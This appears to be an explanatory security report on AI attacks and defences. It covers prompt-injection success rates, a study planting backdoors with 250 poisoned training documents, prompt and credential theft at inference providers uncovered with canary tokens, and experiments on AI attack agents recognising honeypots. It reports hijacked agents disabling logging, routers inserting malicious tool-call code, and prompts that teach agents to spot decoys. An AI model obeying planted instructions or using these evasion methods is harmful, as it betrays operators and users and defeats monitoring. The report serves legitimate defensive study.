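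Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found that a model trained on more attacks can be worse at resisting new ones, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). They retrained one version of a small model on 7,132 working attacks from one automated tool, and another version on 4,282 from a second tool. When tested on attacks that neither had seen, the version trained on the larger set did worse. At its worst, it was hijacked on 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 for the other version. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger set contained more copies and few new ideas. The sample was small, and the team had picked the 40 tasks because they were already weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups.

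The team's own defence rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. With this defence, ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still got through in up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

Outside tests of the leading 2026 models are harder to find. In its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, the security vendor PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, but it has a commercial interest in such findings. Developers' own reporting is uneven. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

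### From one try to a hundred

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can send a hundred emails. If each try has a 1% chance of working and the tries are independent, each one fails with probability 0.99, and all hundred fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 1 - 0.37 = 0.63$$

The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of at least one success. For a rate $p$ and $n$ tries, the formula is $1-(1-p)^n$.

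Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated tries than they would if each try were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent tries at 4.7% would give 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

In the screen-control test of Opus 5, Shade made 2,800 tries and succeeded in 0.54% of them, or about 15. If every try had carried the same independent risk, Shade would have succeeded at least once in around nine of the 14 scenarios, but it succeeded in only one. About one try in 13 worked in that scenario and none worked in the other 13, so the average rate describes no scenario accurately. Because scenarios differ in how easily the model goes wrong, a hundred more tries at one where it resists well may achieve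 nothing. Rewording the same trick may also add little, since a model that resists one version will probably resist close copies.

The risk also rises when attackers can see the model's responses, because they can learn from them and make later tries more likely to work. Some uses are much more exposed than others. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 tries in a restricted coding environment, but that when the same model controlled a screen, attacks worked 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% of the time within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-try figure only to 57.1%.

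Outside the laboratory, the operator can also interrupt the sequence of attempts. More than two hundred emails from one sender ought to attract attention, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. But someone has to look at the alerts, which is less likely in a crisis. Watching for repeated attempts also does little against an attacker who places one text on a public web page and waits for many companies' assistants to read it.

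### Planted training documents

Poisoning starts earlier, when developers train language models on text from the public web, where attackers can also publish documents. The attacker often wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors because the testers don't know the phrase.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text in which the trigger was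 followed by gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. A share of 0.1% would have required roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

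Souly and colleagues got similar results with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They also got similar results in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that shapes a model's behaviour, when they taught models to comply with harmful requests if the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

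The experiment does not show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial model. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas an attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. A backdoor that made an agent change a particular setting might need more examples, and Souly and colleagues did not test one. They also did not check whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives later safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor.

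Even the backdoor that makes the model output gibberish could cause an outage during a crisis if an attacker sent the trigger at the right moment. Disconnecting the model would make the trigger harder to deliver, but only while the model read nothing from outside, and the backdoor would remain in the weights.

### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argues that the common comparison with SQL injection, which Vassilev and colleagues also draw, gives developers false hope. Programmers can send commands and data to a database separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such division to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. David C concludes that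 prompt injection may never be fully preventable and warns against products that claim to stop it. Blocking known phrases fails because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

The later results for Opus 5 do not refute David C's claim, because it is about guarantees, and no number of failed attacks can establish one. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios tested, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes as a sign that one form of the problem may be close to solved. The score is impressive, but a defence that failed in 2% of scenarios would still get through all 129 without a failure about 7% of the time. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and had not yet run the public bug bounty in which outsiders attack the live model.

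David C compares the model to a deputy whom an outsider can talk into misusing authority, and recommends giving the model less authority. He endorses the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would have. The cooling contractor has no right to switch off the operator's alarms, so an assistant that has read the contractor's email should not have that right either. It could still summarise the email and suggest a change for staff to make. Ordinary software has to enforce the limit, because a limit written into the prompt is only more text, which the model may not follow.

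This defence works however persuasive the planted text is, so it is more robust than training or filtering. But the operator wanted an assistant that could act during the outage, and now a person has to approve each change. That person may be exhausted and approve everything. A filter that throws out suspicious emails can also discard information the agent needs. In one test that Help Net Security describes, an agent protected by the detection tool PromptGuard finished only 16% of its users' tasks while under attack, because the tool discarded the data along with the planted instruction.

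Permission limits also don't prevent harm that a model can do with the permissions it still has. In one scenario from Gray Swan's competition, an assistant that sorts email marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary, both of which an email assistant needs permission to do. Limits can reduce the worst outcome from a disabled alarm to a missed message, but an operator has to decide whether the smaller harm is tolerable. If it isn't, David C advises considering not using a language model at all.

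### Why a firewall lets the email through

Like the poisoned invoice, the contractor's email gets through a firewall that filters by address and port, because it arrives through the mail server on the usual port and the harm is in the meaning of one sentence. Closing the management port doesn't help either, because the assistant is already inside the network and has its own permission to change settings.

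Planted text can reach a model even when it isn't in a message meant for the model. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* recounts a case described by Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security company Check Point, in which a company used AI agents to read its security logs. Attackers put instructions into a free-text field of ordinary web requests, the logs recorded the field, and an agent that read it stopped logging the attackers' activity for a while. Merveille did not name the company, and his employer sells defences, so the case is weak evidence that such attacks are common. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it means that a filter can reject a request and still deliver its text to the model by logging it.

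Blocking outgoing connections helps after the model has followed the planted instruction. If the assistant's machine can reach only a short list of approved addresses, a hijacked assistant can't send files to the attacker's server or download further instructions from it. Data theft seems to be a common aim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the vendor Ox Security scanned about 542,000 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the agent skills (add-on instructions for AI agents) that Ox flagged as suspicious, 44% instructed the agent to send data out.

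Stolen data can still leave through an approved address, as it did through the relay on Hugging Face's own site in July 2026. No rule about outgoing traffic would have protected the temperature alarms, because the assistant could switch them off without sending anything outside the building.

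## What bait and internet scans show about attacks on AI services

Controlled tests measure how often an attack could work, but they don't show who is attacking AI services or what the attackers take. Researchers can learn some of this by planting bait in working services and waiting for someone to use it, or by scanning the internet for servers that attackers could also find.

### Two million prompts with bait in them

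From July to November 2026, a team at the American security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, such as keys to empty accounts at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, led the work and published the results on November 19. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the findings in detail.

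Each secret was a canary token that appeared in only one request to one provider. When someone tried a key, the researchers could therefore look up which prompt had leaked, when they had sent it and to which provider.

Knowing which request leaked doesn't always identify the company that leaked it, because a request may pass through several. A router such as OpenRouter, for example, forwards customers' requests to a pool of inference providers. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and checked which routes led to someone using the secrets. If only the secrets sent through one reseller are used, the leak is probably at that reseller or at a company it passes requests to.

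Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems that it couldn't identify. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, the team studied error messages nested inside other error messages, which can reveal a company further down the chain. The team also studied image fetches. If a prompt links to an image on the researchers' server, they can see which computer fetches it.

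### Three providers with intruders inside

Dragos found that attackers had stolen data from at least three inference providers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three knew about the theft until Dragos told them.

In the largest breach, the thief took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. The thief got every request from those windows, including some that the provider had rejected before a model ran. A gateway can reject a request before it reaches the model server, for example because the customer has exceeded a usage limit. An intruder who could read only the model server's memory, or a log of finished answers, would not have seen rejected requests. Dragos therefore concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it first reached the provider.

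The theft was complete, which fits this explanation. Large providers usually spread accepted requests over many model servers, so an intruder on one server would see only some of them. The thief could also have read a log of incoming requests, if the provider kept one that included the text of rejected requests. But the gateway would normally write such a log, so the provider would still have to start its search at the gateway. Rebuilding only the model servers would not have removed the thief.

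The thief tested some keys within hours, then listed the accounts' storage, searched AWS's password stores and tried to create keys for Bedrock, the AWS service that runs hosted models. The thief also tried to add new users, who could have kept access after the owner cancelled the stolen key. The bait keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same attacker added ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing break-ins, on November 1. According to The Hacker News, the attacker used it only to check that the keys still worked.

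One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at once, because secrets from both were used from the same rented server. Dragos has evidence only about its own prompts, but the providers handled these alongside real customers' requests, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves copied those requests too. Real credentials would have let the thieves do more damage than keys to empty accounts. After the Fireworks AI breaches, for instance, an attacker used a stolen key and then passwords in stored coding sessions to plant a tampered software add-on at the code-editor company Cursor, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

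Some of the stolen requests carried a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which a provider promises not to store prompts routinely after processing them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that these requests were in the two smaller breaches. The thefts don't prove that those providers broke the promise, because an intruder can copy a prompt while the provider is processing it, even if the provider deletes its own copy immediately afterward.

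### Leaks that needed no break-in

Some prompts leaked because a company authorized to handle them misused its access. One inference marketplace sends requests to the reseller with the lowest price. Dragos found resellers who offered models cheaply, turned on the ordinary logging feature and collected customers' prompts. These resellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to the researchers' test servers. The same machine later tried several of the AWS keys.

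One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a router whose operator forwarded some traffic there without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this. Dragos did not name the router or the marketplace, and did not say that the marketplace belonged to OpenRouter.

Other prompts leaked at the company that made the model. Moore identified this company as MiniMax, a Chinese developer, in *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard. From July to October, MiniMax's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention. The systems also opened links sent through American companies that resell MiniMax's models.

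The visits happened only when a provider forwarded the request to MiniMax's cloud, not when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines. The model was the same in both cases and only the company handling the prompt changed, so the model itself was not opening the links.

MiniMax replied that its security software had extracted links from forwarded messages, stored them and opened some to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. This could account for the automatic visits, but the visits to one link are harder to explain. Someone posted that link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, 24 days after Dragos sent it in a prompt. Three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

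Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had another copy. The Hacker News reports this as proof that the person was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt, but the link could have come from a list of stored links, which MiniMax acknowledges having kept. Even so, a person sharing the link in a chat is different from software checking it for threats. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* notes that MiniMax's statement did not address the chat. After the link visits stopped on October 22, Moore observed attempts to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts. The statement did not address these attempts either, and it is unclear who made them.

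### OpenRouter removes providers

Three days after Dragos published its results, OpenRouter removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It also withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. The researchers had flagged some of these, and OpenRouter added others as a precaution. Endpoints must pass a validation test to regain the status, and OpenRouter is adapting the bait method to keep testing. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

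As of December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers. They may not be the three that Dragos found compromised, because OpenRouter was also investigating providers that seemed to be breaking their own data policies.

Notices from several hosting companies give some independent support for the kinds of leak that Dragos described. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* mentions notices from Phala, Together AI and Novita, and reports no link between them and OpenRouter's removal of the three providers. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, Phala said an attacker had compromised a server that processed customers' requests on October 21 and 22, and possibly until November 8. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a credential, which let an outsider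 download stored prompts from June and July. A configuration error at Novita had sent some requests to MiniMax's own service for more than five months.

### How quickly thieves use a leaked key

Researchers had used bait keys to study AI theft before. In June 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a working AWS key in a file on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that the first attempts to use it came within minutes. Heavy use began about 40 days later, when the account processed more than 75,000 prompts in two days.

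Permiso had turned on logging, so it could read the prompts and the answers. Most were sexual role-play with invented characters, and a small percentage involved child sexual abuse. The pattern suggested that the thief was running a chatbot service and leaving Permiso to pay for the model. AWS had warned Permiso about the leaked key on the first day and applied a quarantine policy on August 1. Going by these dates, the heavy use came a few days after the quarantine, so the policy apparently didn't cut off access to the models.

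AWS objected that Permiso had deliberately ignored good security practice. Anyone who builds a honeypot does this to some degree, and it doesn't change what the thief did once inside. But 75,000 prompts is a poor estimate of what a typical victim would lose, because an ordinary customer might have cancelled the key after the first warning.

Later experiments also found that thieves react quickly. The security company Entro leaked working AWS keys with limited permissions. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that attackers first tried to explore what a key could do after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the fastest. An operator who reviews alerts once a day would be too late to prevent the first use of a leaked key.

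A working key lets researchers see what a thief wants, but it also lets the thief run up bills and produce abusive material. The bait that ai.rud.is (2026) describes avoids this with a rule that denies every action. It issued 52 credentials over three waves of theft and recorded 25 refused calls, all attempts to run an AI model. The refusals prove that someone stole the credentials and wanted a model, but not what they would have done with it. Dragos's keys were a compromise between these two designs, since they worked but opened empty accounts.

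### Bait in 428 routers

Dragos's result is a minimum number of compromised providers, not a rate. An earlier study comes closer to a rate because the researchers reported how many routers they tested. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes tests of 28 paid and 400 free routers. The researchers sent AWS bait credentials through them, and 17 of the free routers, or about 4%, interacted with the credentials. One router took money from a cryptocurrency wallet whose private key the researchers had used as bait.

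Nine routers, one of them paid, also inserted malicious code into tool calls, the commands that a model sends to a customer's computer. The customer's software runs an altered command because its format is still valid. One router made such changes only after 50 requests, so a customer who sent it ten test prompts would have found nothing wrong. Another made them only in sessions where the software ran commands without asking the user.

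### Counting servers left open

In an internet scan, a program tries the same port at many addresses and counts those where an AI server answers without asking for a password. Unlike bait, a scan doesn't require waiting for an attacker.

Attackers can run the same scan, as they did with Ray, an open-source system for spreading AI work across many machines. Anyone who could reach Ray's dashboard could run programs on those machines without logging in. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, regarded this as intended behaviour because users were supposed to keep Ray inside a protected network, but many didn't. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray servers for at least seven months, in a campaign that put thousands of servers at risk. The attackers stole passwords and access tokens and used the machines' expensive processors to mine cryptocurrency.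 In November 2025 Oligo reported more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers.

Counts of exposed AI servers depend heavily on how researchers make them. In September 2025 Cisco's Talos security team reported about 1,100 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for operating open-weight models. About a fifth had a model ready to respond to requests. Four months later, the security company SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys reported 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries. The difference between the two counts does not measure growth, because Talos ran a brief search, while the later study added up every server it saw over nearly ten months, including machines that were online only some of the time. The later total may also include some home computers more than once, because their addresses can change.

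A server can be open to the internet without having been compromised. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes an unprotected database belonging to Vyro AI, a company that makes chatbot and image apps. It contained 116 gigabytes of logs with users' prompts and the tokens that kept them logged in. Cybernews found it in April 2025, about two months after search engines for connected devices first listed it. Attackers could have found it the same way, but the scan does not show whether any did.

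Honeypots that imitate AI servers can record who tries to get in. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on decoy Ollama servers from October 2025 to January 2026. Two addresses accounted for 80,469 of them, in an 11-day search for models that outsiders could query. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people attack AI servers.

The router researchers also set up weakly protected relays as decoys at 20 domain names and 20 internet addresses. The relays, which pass requests on to AI models, received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Others then routed requests through the relays, which processed about two billion tokens. This traffic included 99 leaked credentials and 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could run commands without approval. Whoever controls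 such a relay can alter those commands, so a badly protected relay can give attackers access to the computers of people who don't know it exists.

### What silence from the bait means

A bait key is too long to guess, so its use has few innocent explanations. The used keys that Dragos saw came from particular providers and particular periods. If the researchers had leaked their own list of keys, keys sent to many unrelated providers should have been used.

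A visit to a bait link is weaker evidence than a login with a bait key, because security software may open links automatically, as MiniMax says its software did. Neither shows who was responsible. For example, Dragos detected unusual internet activity from the Moscow region involving links sent to MiniMax, but couldn't establish that anyone in Russia had opened them.

Silence is much harder to interpret. Suppose an intruder copies a fraction $f$ of a provider's requests and tries a fraction $u$ of the keys in them. If each request is equally likely to be among those copied, and the intruder chooses keys to try at random, the chance that all $n$ bait keys go unused is:

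$$(1-fu)^n$$

If an intruder copies one request in a thousand and tries half the keys they find, there is a 90% chance that they will try none of 200 bait keys. With 10,000 bait keys, that chance falls below 1%. But the October thief took everything in a few short windows, so a customer who sent 10,000 keys outside those windows would not have detected the theft. Spreading bait keys over time can therefore matter more than sending more of them.

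Adding more bait doesn't help if $u$ is zero, because the formula gives a 100% chance of silence. A thief who wants to sell access to models or empty bank accounts has a reason to try a key, but a foreign intelligence service that wants to know how an operator will respond to a crisis can read the plans in the operator's prompts without trying any of the keys.

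## Experiments on whether attackers recognise decoys

An intruder who recognises a decoy and leaves it alone produces no record, so operators can't learn from bait in live services how often this happens. Experimenters know where every decoy is and can count the ones attackers pass over. They can also warn some attackers and not others, to separate the effect of a trap from the effect of expecting one.

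### Red-teamers who expected a trap

The Tularosa study had 130 professional red-teamers, whom organisations pay to attack their own networks, spend two days trying to break into identical copies of a simulated network. One group faced decoys without warning. Another heard that there might be deception, although its network contained none. A third got both the decoys and the warning, and a control group got neither.

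The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens, network traffic and alerts from the decoys. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that both the decoys and the warning affected how far the red-teamers got towards real targets. Those who believed in the deception more often expressed confusion, self-doubt and frustration. A survey of the field, *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), reports that they also took much longer to act. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) adds that people who had merely heard the warning put in more effort and made less progress, even when they couldn't reliably tell which machines were decoys. An operator might therefore slow a human intruder just by making it known that it uses decoys.

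### How often people take bait

*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer and colleagues, 2024) tested bait more cheaply, using an online questionnaire. Its 47 participants, who included security professionals and people who play in hacking competitions, looked at snapshots like those an intruder collects while exploring, such as a list of files or a log of web requests. They marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps. Some snapshots contained one of 25 kinds of bait, some one of 19 real weaknesses, and some neither. After eight practice snapshots, participants saw the rest in random order.

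Participants marked the bait for attack about 37% of the time and correctly identified 44% of the real weaknesses. The bait also distracted them, reducing their chance of spotting a real weakness by about 22% on average. A decoy that distracts attackers gives real systems some protection even if nobody is watching for its alerts.

### Twenty-one models take the same test

Prinos, Brush and Denton, of the security company Horizon3.ai, gave the questionnaire to 21 language models from ten providers in *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026). The models made 10,962 decisions on 174 queries, which works out at three passes through the set for each model. The company's white paper on the study, *Hacking the Hackers*, compares the results with those of the 47 people.

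| What the attacker marked for attack | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Bait in file listings | 42% | 82% |
| Bait in web server settings files | 54% | 87% |
| Bait in web responses | 36% | 84% |
| Bait in web requests | 30% | 70% |
| All bait | 37% | 78.5% |
| Real weaknesses | 44% | 77.6% |

Every model took the bait more often than the average person, with rates from 61% to 92%. The white paper reports that when a model's written reasoning mentioned a suspected trap, the model attacked it anyway 73% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of cases and took 73% of the bait. Llama 4 Maverick, an older open-weight model from Meta, mentioned one in 10% of cases and took 68%. Across all the models, recognising traps had almost no correlation with resisting them.

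The table suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gap between people and models, which is that the models marked more lines of both kinds. They marked about twice as much bait as people did, but also nearly twice as many real weaknesses, so the higher bait count does not by itself show that they were more gullible. People marked real weaknesses slightly more often than bait, and the models marked both at about the same rate, so neither group was good at telling them apart.

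Some of the evidence that models attack traps they have recognised is also weaker than it looks. In one of the white paper's examples, a model correctly dismissed two lines as bait, then attacked a third that was also bait. It had described the third line as a valuable target, so the example doesn't show it attacking a known trap. The white paper also sets the rate at which models took obvious fake passwords and keys (83–100%) beside the rate at which people recognised them (46–66%), but taking bait and recognising it are different behaviours.

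The models also differed from people in that bait had no statistically significant effect on whether they went after real weaknesses. Horizon3.ai concludes that a decoy can reveal an AI attacker but won't draw it away from anything valuable. It advises companies to plant a lot of conspicuous bait and rely on the alerts. The company sells security products and addressed the white paper to executives who buy them, so the advice deserves more caution than the measurements.

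Choosing a line on a questionnaire is also very different from breaking into a network. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered a single fixed prompt, without tools or any memory of earlier steps. Marking a suspicious line carried no risk. In a real intrusion, the same choice might alert the defenders, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have a reason to leave doubtful files alone. A real attacker can also try something, realise that it is fake and move on, but the questionnaire allowed only one answer per snapshot.

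*AgentLSD* (2026) found that it matters whether an AI agent moves on after touching a decoy. The agents worked through security tasks seeded with decoy web addresses and canary tokens, and touched at least one decoy in 39% to 57% of the trapped runs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V4 touched decoys most often, but it usually spent some extra reasoning on the decoy and then left after about four steps. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, touched them less often but typically spent about 14 steps on decoy addresses, and its performance was more fragile.

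### Honeyval: decoys run by a language model

A decoy has to be convincing enough to keep an attacker that can leave. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can run such a decoy. They gave a model the published description of a web application and had it make up a reply to each request. No real application existed behind the replies, so an attacker could never succeed. They did this for 16 applications and had AI agents attack the decoys, each with a specific goal such as deleting a database table or changing an administrator's password.

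The researchers tested two simple agents they had built and two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. They told the agents to give up if the goal seemed impossible and let them report a suspected honeypot and leave. The reporting option revealed that decoys were possible, but the agents had no special instructions for spotting one.

Decoys run by a language model received an average of 78.5 requests per attack, compared with 30.7 for simple decoys that replied from fixed rules. The agents recognised the great majority of the simple decoys but only 24% of those run by a language model. Gemini CLI identified more decoys than the other agents, but it also labelled many real applications as decoys, so its classifications were of little use.

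Each agent and each decoy could spend up to $10 on a run. On average, the attackers' model bills were 3.5 times the decoys'. The ratio depended on which models the two sides used, and an agent running on the cheap Gemini 3 Flash spent less than several of the decoys it attacked. Vero and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because their decoy reread the whole conversation before every reply. The comparison covers only model bills, not the cost of the staff who would have to set up a decoy and read what it recorded.

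Attackers recognised the decoy more often when its model had more ambitious instructions. When the researchers told the model to convince attackers that the application was secure, the average attack grew to 102 requests, but the detection rate rose from 24% to 45%. When they told it to try prompt injection against suspected AI agents, attacks shortened to 49 requests and agents identified half of the decoys. The model also sent injections in reply to harmless test requests, which would be a nuisance for staff checking the decoy.

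The agents in these tests were capable attackers. On real, deliberately vulnerable versions of the same applications, Claude Code reached its goal in 99% of runs and the weakest agent in 59%. But each agent faced a single application and had a full description of it in advance. An intruder in a company network has to choose among many machines and can compare a decoy with the machines around it.

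### Rouxii: attackers that know the decoys

Knowing how to recognise a decoy is much more useful to an attacker than knowing that one might exist. Cordeiro and colleagues measured the difference with Rouxii, an attack program in which a language model decides what to examine and ordinary software examines it. They ran two versions with the same models, tools and targets, but the informed version's prompt also explained known signs of honeypots and how to interpret them.

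The targets were three widely used open-source honeypots, one imitating a remote-login service and two imitating industrial equipment. The researchers arranged these into 11 networks, some of which also included a real login service, and ran everything 12 times with three open-weight models. They ran the same test on two existing attack programs, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, the second of which attacks only login services.

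| Attacker | Decoys it identified | Real login services it called decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Rouxii, uninformed | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 7 of 142 (5%) |
| Rouxii, informed | 979 of 1,008 (97%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |
| PentestGPT | 106 of 1,008 (11%) | 19 of 101 (19%) |
| HackingBuddy | 31 of 198 (16%) | 35 of 182 (19%) |

The models in the uninformed version collected almost exactly the same evidence as those in the informed one, but were less likely to infer from it that a system was a decoy. The gap was widest for the industrial decoys, where identification rose from 11% in the uninformed version to 97% in the informed one. This is probably partly because models are trained on far more text about login services than about fuel-tank gauges. Without any help, Google's Gemma model identified all 48 fake login services and none of the 288 other decoys.

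PentestGPT scored low partly because it often stalled, giving a usable verdict on only 38% of the decoys. HackingBuddy's result is more informative, because the tool called real login services fake about as often as it called decoys fake. An attacker relying on its judgement would have avoided real services about as often as decoys.

The 97% figure comes from a test in which the informed prompt covered the particular honeypots used. The researchers didn't try it on decoys that an operator had designed or altered itself. They also had no real industrial equipment, so they couldn't measure how often the informed attacker would mistake a real pump controller for a decoy. All three models were general-purpose and open-weight, and a leading commercial model might need less help.

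Even so, many operators use standard honeypots and neglect them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide scan that identified 7,605 honeypots by sending each a single message. More than a quarter of them had not been updated for at least 31 months. An attacker who recognises a honeypot may also be able to tamper with it. The researchers found that an attacker could disable one of the three and plant false data in another, and they reported both problems to the maintainers before publishing.

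### Dividing five dollars among twenty machines

In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent attacks on a limited budget when it can't be sure which machines are fake. They built a pool of 8 decoys and 12 real, vulnerable machines, gave the agent between $1 and $5 to pay for its model, and counted how many real machines it could break into and confirm as genuine.

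Their agent first examined each machine from outside and rejected the most suspicious. It then ranked the rest by a score:

$$s = bV - (1-b)P - \mu c$$

$b$ is how genuine the machine looks, from 0 to 1, and $V$ is the severity of its known weakness on the same scale. $P$ is a fixed penalty for the risk of entering a decoy, which the researchers set at 0.438. The last term lowers the score as the agent spends money on a machine. In that term, $c$ is the amount the agent has spent there, and $\mu$ rises when the agent is using up its budget too fast.

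For example, if two untouched machines both have a severity of 0.9, one with a genuineness rating of 0.8 scores 0.63 and one with a rating of 0.55 scores 0.30, so the agent starts with the first. Because $\mu$ begins at 10, the second machine scores higher once the agent has spent about 3.5 cents on the first without success. Once inside a machine, the agent ran a further check and left if the machine seemed fake.

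Xie and colleagues compared this agent with one that chose machines at random and one that gave every machine an equal share of the budget. They ran each agent three times at each budget. With $1, each strategy confirmed only one real machine over the three runs. With $5, the careful agent confirmed 11, against nine for equal shares and seven for random choice. None could have confirmed more than 12 over three runs, because the agent could break into only four of the real machines.

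With a $5 budget, the careful agent lost about 18 cents per run to the decoys themselves and the equal-shares agent about 23 cents, both less than 5% of the budget. With a $1 budget, the same 23 cents was nearly a quarter of the equal-shares agent's money. Ordinary decoys may therefore hinder an attacker with a small budget but barely affect one with a large budget.

The careful agent's advantage came mostly from how it decided when to stop. When the researchers removed its first check for decoys, the agent wasted 61 cents per run on decoys but still confirmed ten real machines over three runs. When they removed the term that lowers a machine's score as spending mounts, it confirmed only one.

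These differences are small and come from very few runs, and the agent used o3-mini, a model from early 2025. The check after entry made no mistakes on the eight decoys and eight real cases that Xie and colleagues tried, but they had set up the network so that decoys and real machines differed in the feature the check examined. On a company's network, where some real machines share that feature with decoys, the check would probably reject some real machines.

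### What decoys can still do when attackers expect them

Even an attacker who knows the signs of a honeypot usually has to connect to it to find them. Rouxii's informed agents identified 97% of the decoys, but only after scanning and querying every service. Such contact would mean little on the open internet, where automated scans are constant, but inside a private network it would be suspicious, and staff monitoring the decoys could have received an alert before the agent left.

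Canary tokens are more vulnerable to a knowledgeable attacker, who can read a fake key in a settings file without triggering an alert and then decide not to use it. Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, acknowledges that AI can sift through enough data to pick out badly made ones, and calls AI attackers an existential threat to its business. However, Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* reports encouraging results from 951 attack runs by ten leading models in an AWS test environment. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, a canary gave a warning first. But an attack can take only minutes, which leaves little time to respond.

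Tracebit also repeated the central idea of the Tularosa study by telling some agents that there might be decoys. According to hrbrmstr, the warning sharply reduced their success, with a large drop for Claude Opus 4.7. This is hard to reconcile with Horizon3.ai's finding that models attack traps they have already recognised. Prinos, Brush and Denton acknowledge the conflict and say it needs further study, since the two experiments differed in environment, prompts and decoys.

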